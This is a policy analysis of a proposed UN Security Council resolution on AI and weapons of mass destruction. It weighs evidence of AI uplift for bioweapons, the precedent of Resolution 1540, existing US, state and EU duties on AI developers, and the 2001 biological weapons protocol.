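Sceptics argue that both the trial and the tests leave out the hardest parts of an attack. A group has to obtain a dangerous pathogen, keep producing it without killing its own members, and release it effectively. Hindustan Times reports that no published experiment has measured whether AI helps with a real pathogen or with production at scale. Researchers cannot easily run such an experiment, because making weapon components for it would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

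Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that releasing a deadly agent takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. People also have to work out why a delicate experiment failed, and Hindustan Times reports that nobody can learn this skill from a textbook alone. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, says that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, thinks its findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background.

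This is a good argument against panic about novices in 2025, but it is weaker as a forecast. Users have less need to spot mistakes when models make fewer of them, and Torres himself says that newer models seem less prone to the plausible but wrong answers his team saw. The argument also has less force for people who already have laboratory training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people with advanced degrees in biology to gain more than novices. An attack by a trained insider is realistic, since the FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

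Luca Righetti, another senior author on the trial, says people should not dismiss the fact that any novices produced a virus at all. That is fair, but it is an argument against an AI resolution as well as for one, because five of the nine people who finished the core tasks had no AI. Any danger those five pose comes from the internet, a stocked laboratory and persistence, and a rule about AI models would not reduce it.

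### How the American government judges the risk

The US government accepts in principle that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy, describes AI as a source of cures and a possible new route to harmful pathogens, but does not quantify the danger. Its biosecurity section proposes domestic measures, calling for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, and for CAISI and the security agencies to keep testing models for national security risks.

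The Trump administration's staffing suggests that it gives the threat a lower priority. As many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, three former officials told the Washington Post (the report also ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, 2026). After Donald Trump returned to office, the White House cut the team, and at times nobody there worked solely on the subject, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up teams at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It shut the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak.

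By August 2026, the work had fallen to a few people. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* lists a junior fellow without access to classified information, a part-time RAND researcher, two CIA employees and an Air Force doctor. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* reports that a former official told the Post the administration had "kneecapped" its own ability to make lasting policy. The White House replied that its commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing" and pointed to the Action Plan.

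Officials paid more attention to the threat as 2026 went on. In May OpenAI offered selected government users early access to GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life sciences model, and said it had briefed the White House and several agencies on its approach (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). By August the company had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and about six agencies, The Jerusalem Post reports, citing the Post's account from a person familiar with the meetings. UNN adds that the administration began to favour some government control over unreleased models after new ones proved able to break into computer networks. In the autumn the government issued new rules on orders of synthetic DNA.

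Calls to rebuild the lost capacity continued, including the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026). However large the threat is, US officials would have to judge whether "material help" in a draft resolution is a sensible threshold, and a government with few specialists may have to rely on briefings from companies that the resolution would affect. The staff cuts could just as well reflect a wish to shrink the White House or undo Biden's policies, so they alone do not show that officials have studied the risk and found it small.

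### What each level of threat would make a resolution worth

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a rough way to connect laboratory results with the stakes. It covered 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group in Active Site's trial to succeed, about five times the real figure, and the virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

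The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's result. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

For an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, a rise in probability from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion to the expected damage in that year. If a resolution prevented a tenth of that increase, it would save an expected $400 million a year worldwide. This figure depends on forecasts that vary widely, and half of the original respondents gave answers outside the range from 0.005% to 1%. Their estimates also include laboratory accidents, which a resolution about weapons would not prevent, and nobody has measured what share of attacks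 such a resolution would stop.

If uplift stays close to the trial's central estimate of 1.4, a misuse-only draft would benefit the United States slightly. It would confirm that existing prohibitions apply when someone uses AI, and it might give prosecutors in countries with weak laws a clearer offence to charge. The security case for a safeguards draft would be poor, because the draft would impose testing on every developer to reduce a risk that depends mostly on materials, laboratories and skilled people.

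If AI instead mainly helps trained scientists, fewer people could misuse it, but each would be more dangerous. Criminal law and the vetting of laboratory staff would still provide much of the protection. A duty to test models could also help, provided it covered specialised design tools.

The case for a safeguards draft is much stronger if AI makes novices several times more capable than they are now. Police can watch a limited number of trained suspects, but not every aggrieved person with a computer. Limits on the models would then matter more than punishment after an attack, and governments would have to impose them before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model.

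However much AI helps attackers, what the United States gains from a binding resolution depends on where the capable models are. If the dangerous help came only from closed models on American companies' servers, Congress could require safeguards for foreign and domestic users alike, and a Security Council decision would add little. But a capable open-weight model from another country would still be available to Americans and their enemies, however strictly Washington regulated its own firms. Materials for a weapon can also cross borders. In 2025 a Microsoft team showed that AI could disguise dangerous DNA sequences from suppliers' screening, Hindustan Times reports, though the team never made the sequences to test whether they would work. An outbreak can also reach the United States even if every step of the attack took place abroad.

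Officials deciding now must rely on uncertain evidence, and the next trial could change the answer. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Results near those figures would support a narrow text or none. If about 25% succeeded while the internet-only group stayed at about 5%, the forecasters would have badly underestimated the newer models, and the United States would have a much stronger security reason to want safeguards in other countries.

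## What the United States has gained from Resolution 1540

Supporters of an AI resolution can point to Resolution 1540 as a precedent that served the United States well. Through it, the United States got every other government to accept duties that American law already largely met, without sending a treaty to the Senate or admitting any new inspectors. An AI resolution could repeat that result only if the conditions that kept the burden on the United States low still hold.

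### From a speech to a unanimous vote

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He asked the Security Council to require all UN members to criminalise the proliferation of WMD, adopt strict export controls "consistent with international standards" and secure sensitive materials inside their borders, and he offered American help with drafting and enforcing the laws. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) reports that the British government had already circulated a paper within the European Union early that year suggesting a counter-proliferation committee. Two days after Bush spoke, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told the Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years.

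The argument for the resolution grew stronger in early 2004, when the full reach of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network became public. Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear bomb, ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. The United States and its partners stopped a German-owned ship that was carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. Bush described the case in a speech on 11 February 2004 and urged the Council to pass his proposal quickly. He had made the proposal before the network became public, but the scandal gave American diplomats a concrete example of traders moving weapons technology through countries with weak export laws.

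The drafting took seven months. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the United States spent nearly three months writing its proposal, three more winning over the other permanent members and a final month persuading the rest of the Council. Datan dates the first draft among the five permanent members somewhat earlier, to October 2003. Russia had its own text, and at times a new version appeared every three or four days.

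Between the versions of 16 and 19 December, the drafters invoked Chapter VII for the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls. They also required states to enforce the controls as well as establish them, and extended the controls to "equipment and technology", Datan found. Without the word "technology", nobody could argue today that an AI model's weights might fall under paragraph 3.

The United States formally submitted the draft resolution on 24 March 2004. The text in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004) only "called upon" states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that seek WMD. The version put to the vote used "decides" instead, so the ban on state support became binding only in the last month before the vote. American officials wanted to finish in April, while Germany held the Council's presidency,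 because Pakistan was the most uneasy member and would take over in May. All fifteen members voted in favour on 28 April, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004).

### What Washington gave up

Early drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would contribute to proliferation. With that language, the Council would have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led coalition that intercepts suspect cargoes. China doubted the legality of stopping ships at sea and was the last permanent member to accept the draft. The adopted resolution asks states only to take "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

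Reporters asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, several times whether Washington had dropped the word to win China's support. He would not say, but replied that nothing in the draft prevented the initiative from continuing. China's ambassador said in the debate of 22 April that the sponsors had removed the reference at his delegation's request, according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. The United States lost little by the concession, since the coalition went on working under existing law.

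Pakistan obtained more concessions. An early draft had stressed the importance of all states adopting the existing arms control treaties. Pakistan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sponsors limited the passage to states already party to those treaties. They also made clear that the resolution applied only to future conduct, which protected Pakistan from new demands over Khan. After the vote, Pakistan's ambassador said the country would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites.

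As a result, the resolution did not reach Khan, although concern about his network had helped win support for it. Datan doubts that its definition of a non-state actor would have covered him in any case, because his business was so closely tied to the Pakistani state. The resolution was better suited to the network's private suppliers in other countries. The controls in paragraph 3 clearly cover a factory that makes centrifuge parts for export, and in 2010 Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law. Bush had asked for this kind of law, though the Khan scandal and direct American pressure also pushed Malaysia towards it.

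Germany and many other states wanted the resolution to mention disarmament, arguing that terrorists cannot steal weapons that no longer exist. The sponsors mentioned disarmament in the preamble, which is not binding. Datan suspects that they had left it out of the early drafts so that they would have something to concede.

A less visible concession has probably mattered more. Bush had asked for export controls that met international standards, but the resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" ones and leaves each state to decide what those words mean. In March 2004 a spokesman for the American mission admitted that nobody had yet developed standards for judging whether a government complied, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*. He also confirmed that a government in breach might face threats of sanctions or military force. By the April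 debate, the United States and Britain, the leading sponsors, were assuring other members that the text was not about enforcement.

The United States also resisted a committee to follow up the resolution and agreed to the final version only two weeks before the vote. The adopted text gave the committee two years, up from six months in the March draft. American diplomats have since become some of the committee's firmest defenders.

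### American stewardship

Republican and Democratic administrations have both supported the resolution. The Security Council, including the United States, has voted unanimously for every extension of the Committee's mandate since 2006.

The current administration continues to defend the Committee's experts. A proposal from the experts goes ahead only if no Committee member objects. Security Council Report noted in March 2026 that the United States wants looser supervision, while Russia wants the experts to work under the Committee's strict direction. In November 2025, the American delegate complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

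The administration rejects global governance of AI but has been asking for more freedom for an international body that works on weapons. A supporter of an AI resolution could cite this as proof that Washington does not object to UN bodies in principle. The comparison is limited, because the 1540 experts advise governments and have no authority over American companies.

At the Security Council's briefing on 16 March 2026, the United States spoke first for the 1540 Committee and then for itself. In its national statement, according to UN Transcripts, it called Resolution 1540 the foundation of global efforts to keep WMD from non-state actors. It credited the Committee with supporting national action plans in Costa Rica, Nigeria and Panama and with arranging for Botswana and South Africa to help each other. It said the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were among those trying to obtain such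 weapons and delivery systems through illicit trade. It urged all states to adopt and enforce effective laws, offered American help, and said countries could prevent proliferation "only through coordinated global actions".

Sponsors of an AI draft would probably quote that last phrase back to Washington. The delegate was not talking about AI, but the reasoning applies to any danger that can start in one country and reach another.

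#### Who pays

American help reaches other governments through two main channels. The State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme trains licensing and customs officers, helps governments draft export laws and supplies inspection equipment. Congress has usually given it tens of millions of dollars a year. The United States has also made much smaller voluntary payments to a UN disarmament trust fund, which supports workshops and advice on Resolution 1540. Not all of the State Department programme's budget is a cost of the resolution, because the programme began in the 1990s, before the resolution, and the United States would have spent much of the money anyway.

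The cuts of 2025 and 2026 make past budgets a poor guide to how much help the United States can now offer. In January 2025 the administration froze most foreign assistance for review, and in July it dismissed more than 1,300 State Department employees as part of a reorganisation. An official who wants to promise American help under a new resolution should check how much the export-control programme spent in the latest fiscal year and how many staff it has left, because an appropriation from Congress does not guarantee either.

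Other donors are also short of money. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". Other governments still do a significant share of the work. Germany paid for a workshop on Costa Rica's action plan in April 2026. India trained more than 20 officials from nine countries in February, and Japan hosted an export-control seminar for 29 governments that month. France told the Council that it had given several million euros to a UN programme on export controls in Central, South and South-East Asia.

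This cost sharing is one of the clearest American gains. When Germany pays to improve controls in Costa Rica, it also reduces the chance that a trafficker will move dangerous materials through Central America to the United States. An administration that often complains that allies pay too little has some reason to value the arrangement.

### What the Committee's figures show

States were slow to report at first, but nearly all have now done so. The resolution asked for first reports by late October 2004, and 112 governments had filed one by the spring of 2005. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had done so.

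A report is weak evidence of action because the resolution lets governments describe steps they "intend to take". The Committee therefore also keeps a matrix for each country, a table of the laws and other measures the country has adopted. Its experts are updating these tables for the 2027 review, and the Committee asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. A matrix can show that a country has made it a crime to possess a biological weapon, but not whether the police know about the law or whether anyone at the border would recognise the equipment for making one.

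Outside the Committee's statistics, UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control legislation. UNODA rightly presents this as considerable progress over the past decade, but five governments in a major trading region had still not passed such a law 22 years after the Council ordered every state to control its exports.

Requests for help also move slowly. The Committee recently asked 11 governments that had requested help before January 2022 what they still needed. Liberia told the Council in March that it welcomed help with detection equipment for its main airport and the port of Monrovia. Better equipment there would also benefit the United States, since American officers cannot search every cargo at its point of departure.

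Disputes among Council members take up much of the Committee's time. According to Panama, which chaired the Committee in 2025, it could not fully begin its work until May of that year. In August, members were still negotiating the programme of work for a period that would end the following January (1540 Committee, 2025). The chair told the Council that month that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to a United Nations summary of the briefing.

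The number of attacks the resolution has prevented is unknown. No private group had used a nuclear weapon before 2004, so the absence of such an attack since then is weak evidence that the resolution worked. Other influences, including the weapons treaties, the European Union's own strategy and American aid, also led countries to tighten their laws. The resolution did not prevent Islamic State's chemical attacks, because the group ruled territory where no government could enforce its laws.

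The evidence supports the narrower claim that trafficking in these weapons is now a crime in more countries than before, and that American diplomats can cite a binding duty when they ask a government to act. An American official told Arms Control Today in 2004 that the purpose was to give governments the authority and leverage to do "everything within their jurisdiction to stop proliferators". The duty also covers countries outside the treaties, such as India, Israel and Pakistan in the nuclear field. These are good results for a resolution that required few changes in the United States, though nobody can quantify them.

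### The objections of 2004

Many governments accepted the resolution's aim but disliked its method. India complained that the Council was taking on new powers to legislate for the world and asked who would "monitor the monitors". South Africa called it unjust and unsustainable for the Council to make every state change its national law. Pakistan said that fifteen states could not represent the rest, especially when five of them held both nuclear weapons and vetoes.

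The objection has some merit. Chatham House found that before Resolution 1540, the Council had passed only one comparable resolution, Resolution 1373 on terrorism in 2001. Datan points out that Resolution 1373 drew on a treaty governments had recently negotiated on terrorist financing, which gave it a legitimacy that Resolution 1540 lacked. An AI resolution would have an even weaker basis, because no treaty deals specifically with AI and WMD.

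France replied that the Council was setting goals while each state chose its own penalties and practical measures. The sponsors also argued that treaty talks would take too long. Governments had by then been negotiating a convention on nuclear terrorism for years without result. The General Assembly adopted one in April 2005, only a year after Resolution 1540, so the Council saved less time than its defenders expected. However, the convention deals only with nuclear terrorism and binds only the states that join it.

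The United States did not need to worry much about this objection in 2004, because it wrote the resolution. It could use the same argument against a resolution that another state drafted. During the debate, Brazil asked the sponsors to respect the independence of national legislatures, and an American senator could make the same request if the Council ordered Congress to pass an AI law.

Critics also say that the resolution produces laws that nobody enforces. Officials at an export-control forum in Manila in March 2026 partly agreed, saying that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to measure success and that how well a system works in practice matters equally. A defender can answer that enforcement requires a law, since a prosecutor cannot charge a trafficker who has broken none. That defense is fair for the first few years but harder to accept after two decades.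 This suggests that an AI resolution would need money and trained staff from the start.

The lack of verification is the most serious weakness, but it helped secure agreement. Pakistan would not have voted for inspections, and the United States would have had to admit the same inspectors. As a result, a government that passes a weak law can claim to comply, and the Committee cannot check. Washington could accept this in 2004 because any improvement in foreign controls was a gain, and its own intelligence services could watch the worst offenders. The same reasoning would apply to a misuse-only draft, but it applies less well to a safeguards draft, because American developers would bear the cost of strict tests while a foreign competitor might only have to fill in a form.

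### Whether the same terms are available for AI

Most of the work of carrying out Resolution 1540 fell on other countries, because American law already met most of its requirements. By 2004, federal statutes made it a crime to develop or possess biological and chemical weapons, separate laws protected nuclear materials, and the government had run a detailed export-control system for decades. Congress widened some of the offences in December 2004 but did not have to build a new system.

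This condition still holds for a misuse-only draft, because those criminal laws apply whatever tools an offender uses. It does not hold for a safeguards draft, because federal law does not require developers to test their models for such abilities or to limit those abilities. In 2004 the United States asked other countries to move closer to an American standard, but a safeguards draft would require it to pass a new law of its own. Since many of the leading developers are American, it would also have more to regulate than almost any other country.

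Existing lists also made the work of 2004 easier, because treaties and groups of exporting countries had already identified many dangerous chemicals, pathogens and machine parts. The lists were not universal. Chatham House counted little more than 30 members in the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, and 40 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan insisted that such closed groups could not impose their lists on outsiders. Still, a country that wanted to comply could copy a list that specialists had tested in practice.

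No comparable list exists for AI models. The Commerce Department came close in January 2025, when it issued a rule that added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list, but in May the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Negotiators could not borrow a definition that the United States had just abandoned, so they would have to write their own and update it faster than the Council usually works. A misuse-only draft avoids most of this difficulty because it needs to define only the weapons, and the treaties largely do that already.

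The third condition was that the dangerous items were physical, unlike model weights, which nobody can track down once people have downloaded them. Before release, however, the weights are on the developer's computers, and training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide. Regulating the developer before release would therefore be closer to the nuclear controls than trying to track the weights afterwards. This supports the timing in the safeguards draft, at least for frontier models. It does not help with small biological design tools, which a university laboratory can train on far less equipment.

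The same difference weakens a draft that covers only misuse, a problem Resolution 1540 did not face in 2004. Police often catch traffickers because a purchase or shipment exposes them. If someone asks a closed model for help with a weapon, the company may notice, but if they run an open-weight model at home, nobody else sees the exchange. The new offence would then mostly give prosecutors another charge after they had found the suspect through materials, money or an informant.

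Physical controls remain useful against AI-enabled attacks, and Resolution 1540 already requires every state to secure the relevant materials. Better implementation of Resolution 1540 would therefore provide part of the benefit that supporters expect from a new resolution, without requiring governments to agree on what a frontier model is.

Washington also had political advantages in 2004 that it may not have again. It wrote the first proposal, settled the text with the other permanent members before most of the Council joined the talks, and pressed for a vote under a friendly presidency. If France or another member wrote the AI draft, American negotiators would spend their effort removing provisions they disliked. The Council also agreed in 2004 that international law had a gap. The gap is smaller with AI, because Resolution 1540 already covers non-state actors who use AI to seek weapons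 of mass destruction. It doesn't cover the conduct of AI developers, which governments disagree about far more than they do about terrorists.

China could also ask for more in return for its support than it did in 2004, when it wanted the word "interdict" removed. At the March 2026 briefing, it said that the UN should be the main channel for developing rules on emerging technologies, and it condemned the "abuse of export controls" in the name of non-proliferation. Pakistan warned that export-control groups must not become "exclusive syndicates" that serve political and commercial interests. In talks on an AI resolution, both countries could ask for language on access to technology, which other governments would later use to challenge American restrictions on advanced chips. Washington might decide that a ban on misuse, which largely repeats existing law, is not worth that concession.

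Finally, Resolution 1540 came with a credible American offer of help. Many governments had no export-control experts in 2004, and the United States could lend them experienced ones. Few governments today have anyone who can test an AI model for dangerous biological abilities, and the American specialists at CAISI already have American models to test. For a misuse-only draft, existing programmes could add a session on AI to their legal training. A safeguards draft would need a new kind of assistance in countries that have not yet finished writing the laws the Council ordered in 2004.

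## What the resolution would cost American AI firms

A resolution would burden American AI companies only where it added to their existing duties. The largest developers already test whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons, so a misuse-only draft would add almost nothing to their work and a safeguards draft would add fairly little. The supervised draft would add far more, because international officials could read their test results and enter their premises. Small developers that publish their models' weights have few such duties today, and the burden on them would depend mostly on how a government defines a frontier model.

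### What developers already have to do

Some of the existing duties come from documents that companies wrote themselves and can rewrite when they like. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that sets out capability thresholds and the protections that follow from them. According to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also keeps a separate governance document for regulators that covers risk assessment, model reporting, security controls and incident response.

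Federal oversight is also voluntary. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with CAISI, then under a different name, and gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026, the President ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before public release, apparently in response to their hacking abilities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

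On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for advanced AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
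- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

The Accord's monitoring must cover "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The list does not include nuclear weapons. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both honour it while using very different tests.

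The states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A company can hardly follow such a framework without testing its models, although SB 53 does not prescribe a particular test or forbid models from having any particular ability.

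New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law. OpenAI supports both, along with Illinois's SB 315, and says all three emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability. In September California also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern outside auditors. SB 813 creates a process for designating qualified evaluators but does not require developers to hire one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers.

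American companies that sell in Europe also have to follow the European Union's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask for access to the model to run its own evaluation and can fine a developer that breaks the rules. A large American developer therefore already answers to one foreign regulator, but only because it chooses to do business in Europe.

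### The costs that firms could face

#### Compliance work

Developers publish little about what their weapons-related tests cost. The burden depends heavily on a company's size, because a good test costs about the same for any developer. A $5 million testing programme (a figure chosen only for illustration) would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

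Repeating tests for different governments could cost a large developer more than the initial testing. The safeguards draft in the earlier comparison applies to "developers under its jurisdiction", and a company with offices in thirty countries might fall under thirty jurisdictions, each with its own test and threshold. The company would avoid most of the repeated work if governments accepted one another's results, but the draft does not require them to.

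#### Trade secrets and security flaws

A thorough test report describes the dangerous tasks a model can perform and the tricks that get past its safeguards, so attackers could use it as a guide. The model's weights are even more sensitive, because someone who gets access to them can copy the whole product, whereas a visitor to a chemical plant can only remember what he saw.

Under the misuse-only draft, American companies would not have to disclose any of this. Under the safeguards draft, they would deal with an American authority, which would have no duty to share the results abroad. A legislature could limit even that exposure, as SB 53 does by letting developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Under the supervised draft, the results would go to an international body, where Russia and China would presumably expect to hold some of the posts.

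#### Delay

A developer can lose customers if a rival releases a comparable model a month earlier. The safeguards draft would require tests but no official permission, so companies that already test before release would lose little time. The supervised draft would let the international body request more tests and would set no deadline for its requests, so the body could delay a release without formally refusing it.

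Companies already accept some delay. In September OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough. But companies have been less willing to let somebody else make that decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, notes that the framework's outside evaluator could not block a deployment.

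#### Limits on open-weight models

A strict regulator could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights. To avoid that, the company could leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Experiments on small models suggest that this filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but a user can still supply the missing text. Filtering may also make the model less useful to honest biologists.

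Open models also have security benefits. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts many of them, told the Security Council that attacks may increasingly come from proprietary systems while defenders rely on open tools, which are cheaper and more private. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited his own company's defence against an AI attack. Hugging Face has a commercial stake in open models. Delangue was also speaking about cyberattacks, after which a hospital can patch its computers, but no comparable fix works as quickly against a new pathogen.

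The commercial damage would depend on what other countries did. If the United States held back an open model and China allowed a comparable one, American firms would lose users for little gain in security.

#### Rivals that do not comply

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. China could similarly respond to a Security Council resolution by passing a weak law, and it could veto any attempt to punish it. In the United States, courts, whistleblowers and the press could expose a company that skipped a test.

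Chinese companies might evade a Council duty to test their models, which is a good objection to relying on a resolution. But that evasion would not cost money to an American company that already tests its models because of state and European law, since its Chinese rivals have no such duty now. The American company would be worse off only if the resolution made Washington adopt stricter rules than it would otherwise have chosen, and it would gain if even a few foreign rivals started testing.

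#### A wider scope later

A duty to test whether AI models can help with weapons could grow to cover cyberattacks, disinformation or effects on jobs. The United States could veto any attempt by the Council to widen the resolution, so governments are more likely to interpret its terms broadly at home. After Resolution 1373 ordered states to criminalise terrorism without defining it, some governments wrote definitions broad enough to use against political opponents. A government that wanted an American company's model weights could say it needed them to carry out the Council's decision. The company could refuse and leave that market, but it would lose its sales there.

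### The biological weapons protocol that Washington rejected

The United States has weighed costs of this kind before, when other governments wanted to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's members began negotiating a protocol in 1995. After six and a half years, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise text. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to those sites and investigations of suspected violations, and created an international organisation to run the system.

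*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks spoke in favour of using Tóth's text to finish the work on 23 and 24 July 2001. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the American special negotiator, told the talks that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

His speech, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), first addresses whether inspections would work. He said the number of relevant American facilities was in the thousands, perhaps the tens of thousands, and changed often. States would declare only a nearly random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would be to the countries least likely to be cheating, because those countries have most of the world's biological facilities. He said even the most intrusive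 inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information.

Mahley also warned that inspections could expose commercial secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it produces more cheaply than its competitors. The draft let companies shield such things from visitors, but Mahley argued that if a company kept inspectors out of a room, a competitor or a hostile government could accuse it of hiding weapons, and the company could clear its name only by giving up the secret. He also complained that one delegation wanted to delete the references to proprietary information because only "a few advanced countries" cared about it.

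The biotechnology industry had similar fears. Lisa Seachrist, writing for the trade publication BioWorld, quoted an industry source on a proposal that companies declare the exact number of fermenters in a facility. The source said nobody could guarantee that number on any given day, but a mistake might bring bad press and a visit from a knowledgeable inspector.

American officials were at least as worried about biodefence. The United States had the largest declared programme in the talks, and declarations might have shown an enemy which agents the country could not yet defend against. Six weeks after the speech, the public learned that the Defense Department had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials had specific projects to protect, though critics could reply that such projects were a reason for more openness.

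Mahley also said it would be unacceptable to dissolve existing export-control groups once the protocol took effect, as some delegations wanted. He doubted that the Senate would approve the text.

Other experts disagreed. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation when the convention was negotiated, told a House subcommittee two weeks before the speech that completing the protocol would serve American interests despite its flaws. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001), a State Department text from the same hearing, records his testimony. Supporters argued that drug companies were already heavily regulated and would hardly notice the extra burden. A national trial visit to an industrial site produced evidence for both sides. The visitors learned little proprietary information, but they became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter and found it almost impossible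 to show that no weapons work was taking place.

The talks might have failed even without the American rejection, because several states had refused to agree to any text until others accepted their demands on trade and export controls. Washington promised to look for alternatives that would not put biodefence or company secrets at risk, according to *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001). Twenty-five years later, the convention still has no verification body.

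An American official could reuse much of Mahley's speech to argue against the supervised draft. The United States would face most of the inspections because it has so many of the leading developers. Government testers would also face a version of the biodefence problem, because a good test of a model depends on knowing which missing step keeps an attacker from succeeding, and that knowledge may be classified.

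His argument about numbers applies almost unchanged to small biological design tools, but not to frontier models, which few organisations can train. An inspection system could cover frontier models fairly well but could hardly cover the design tools.

None of this counts against the misuse-only draft, which has no inspections. It counts only slightly against the safeguards draft, under which company secrets would stay with American officials.

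### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

Four years before that speech, American chemical companies had lobbied the Senate to let international inspectors into their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. It affected thousands of American companies, including makers of fertiliser and ballpoint pens, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

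Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that his members had at first shared many of the worries that opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention still had. The members then helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping and tested them "over and over again", according to *Industry, business support CWC*, from the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty. The US Commerce Department tested its declaration forms on companies before issuing them. Another leader of the association said senators always seemed surprised that the industry supported the treaty, according to Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*.

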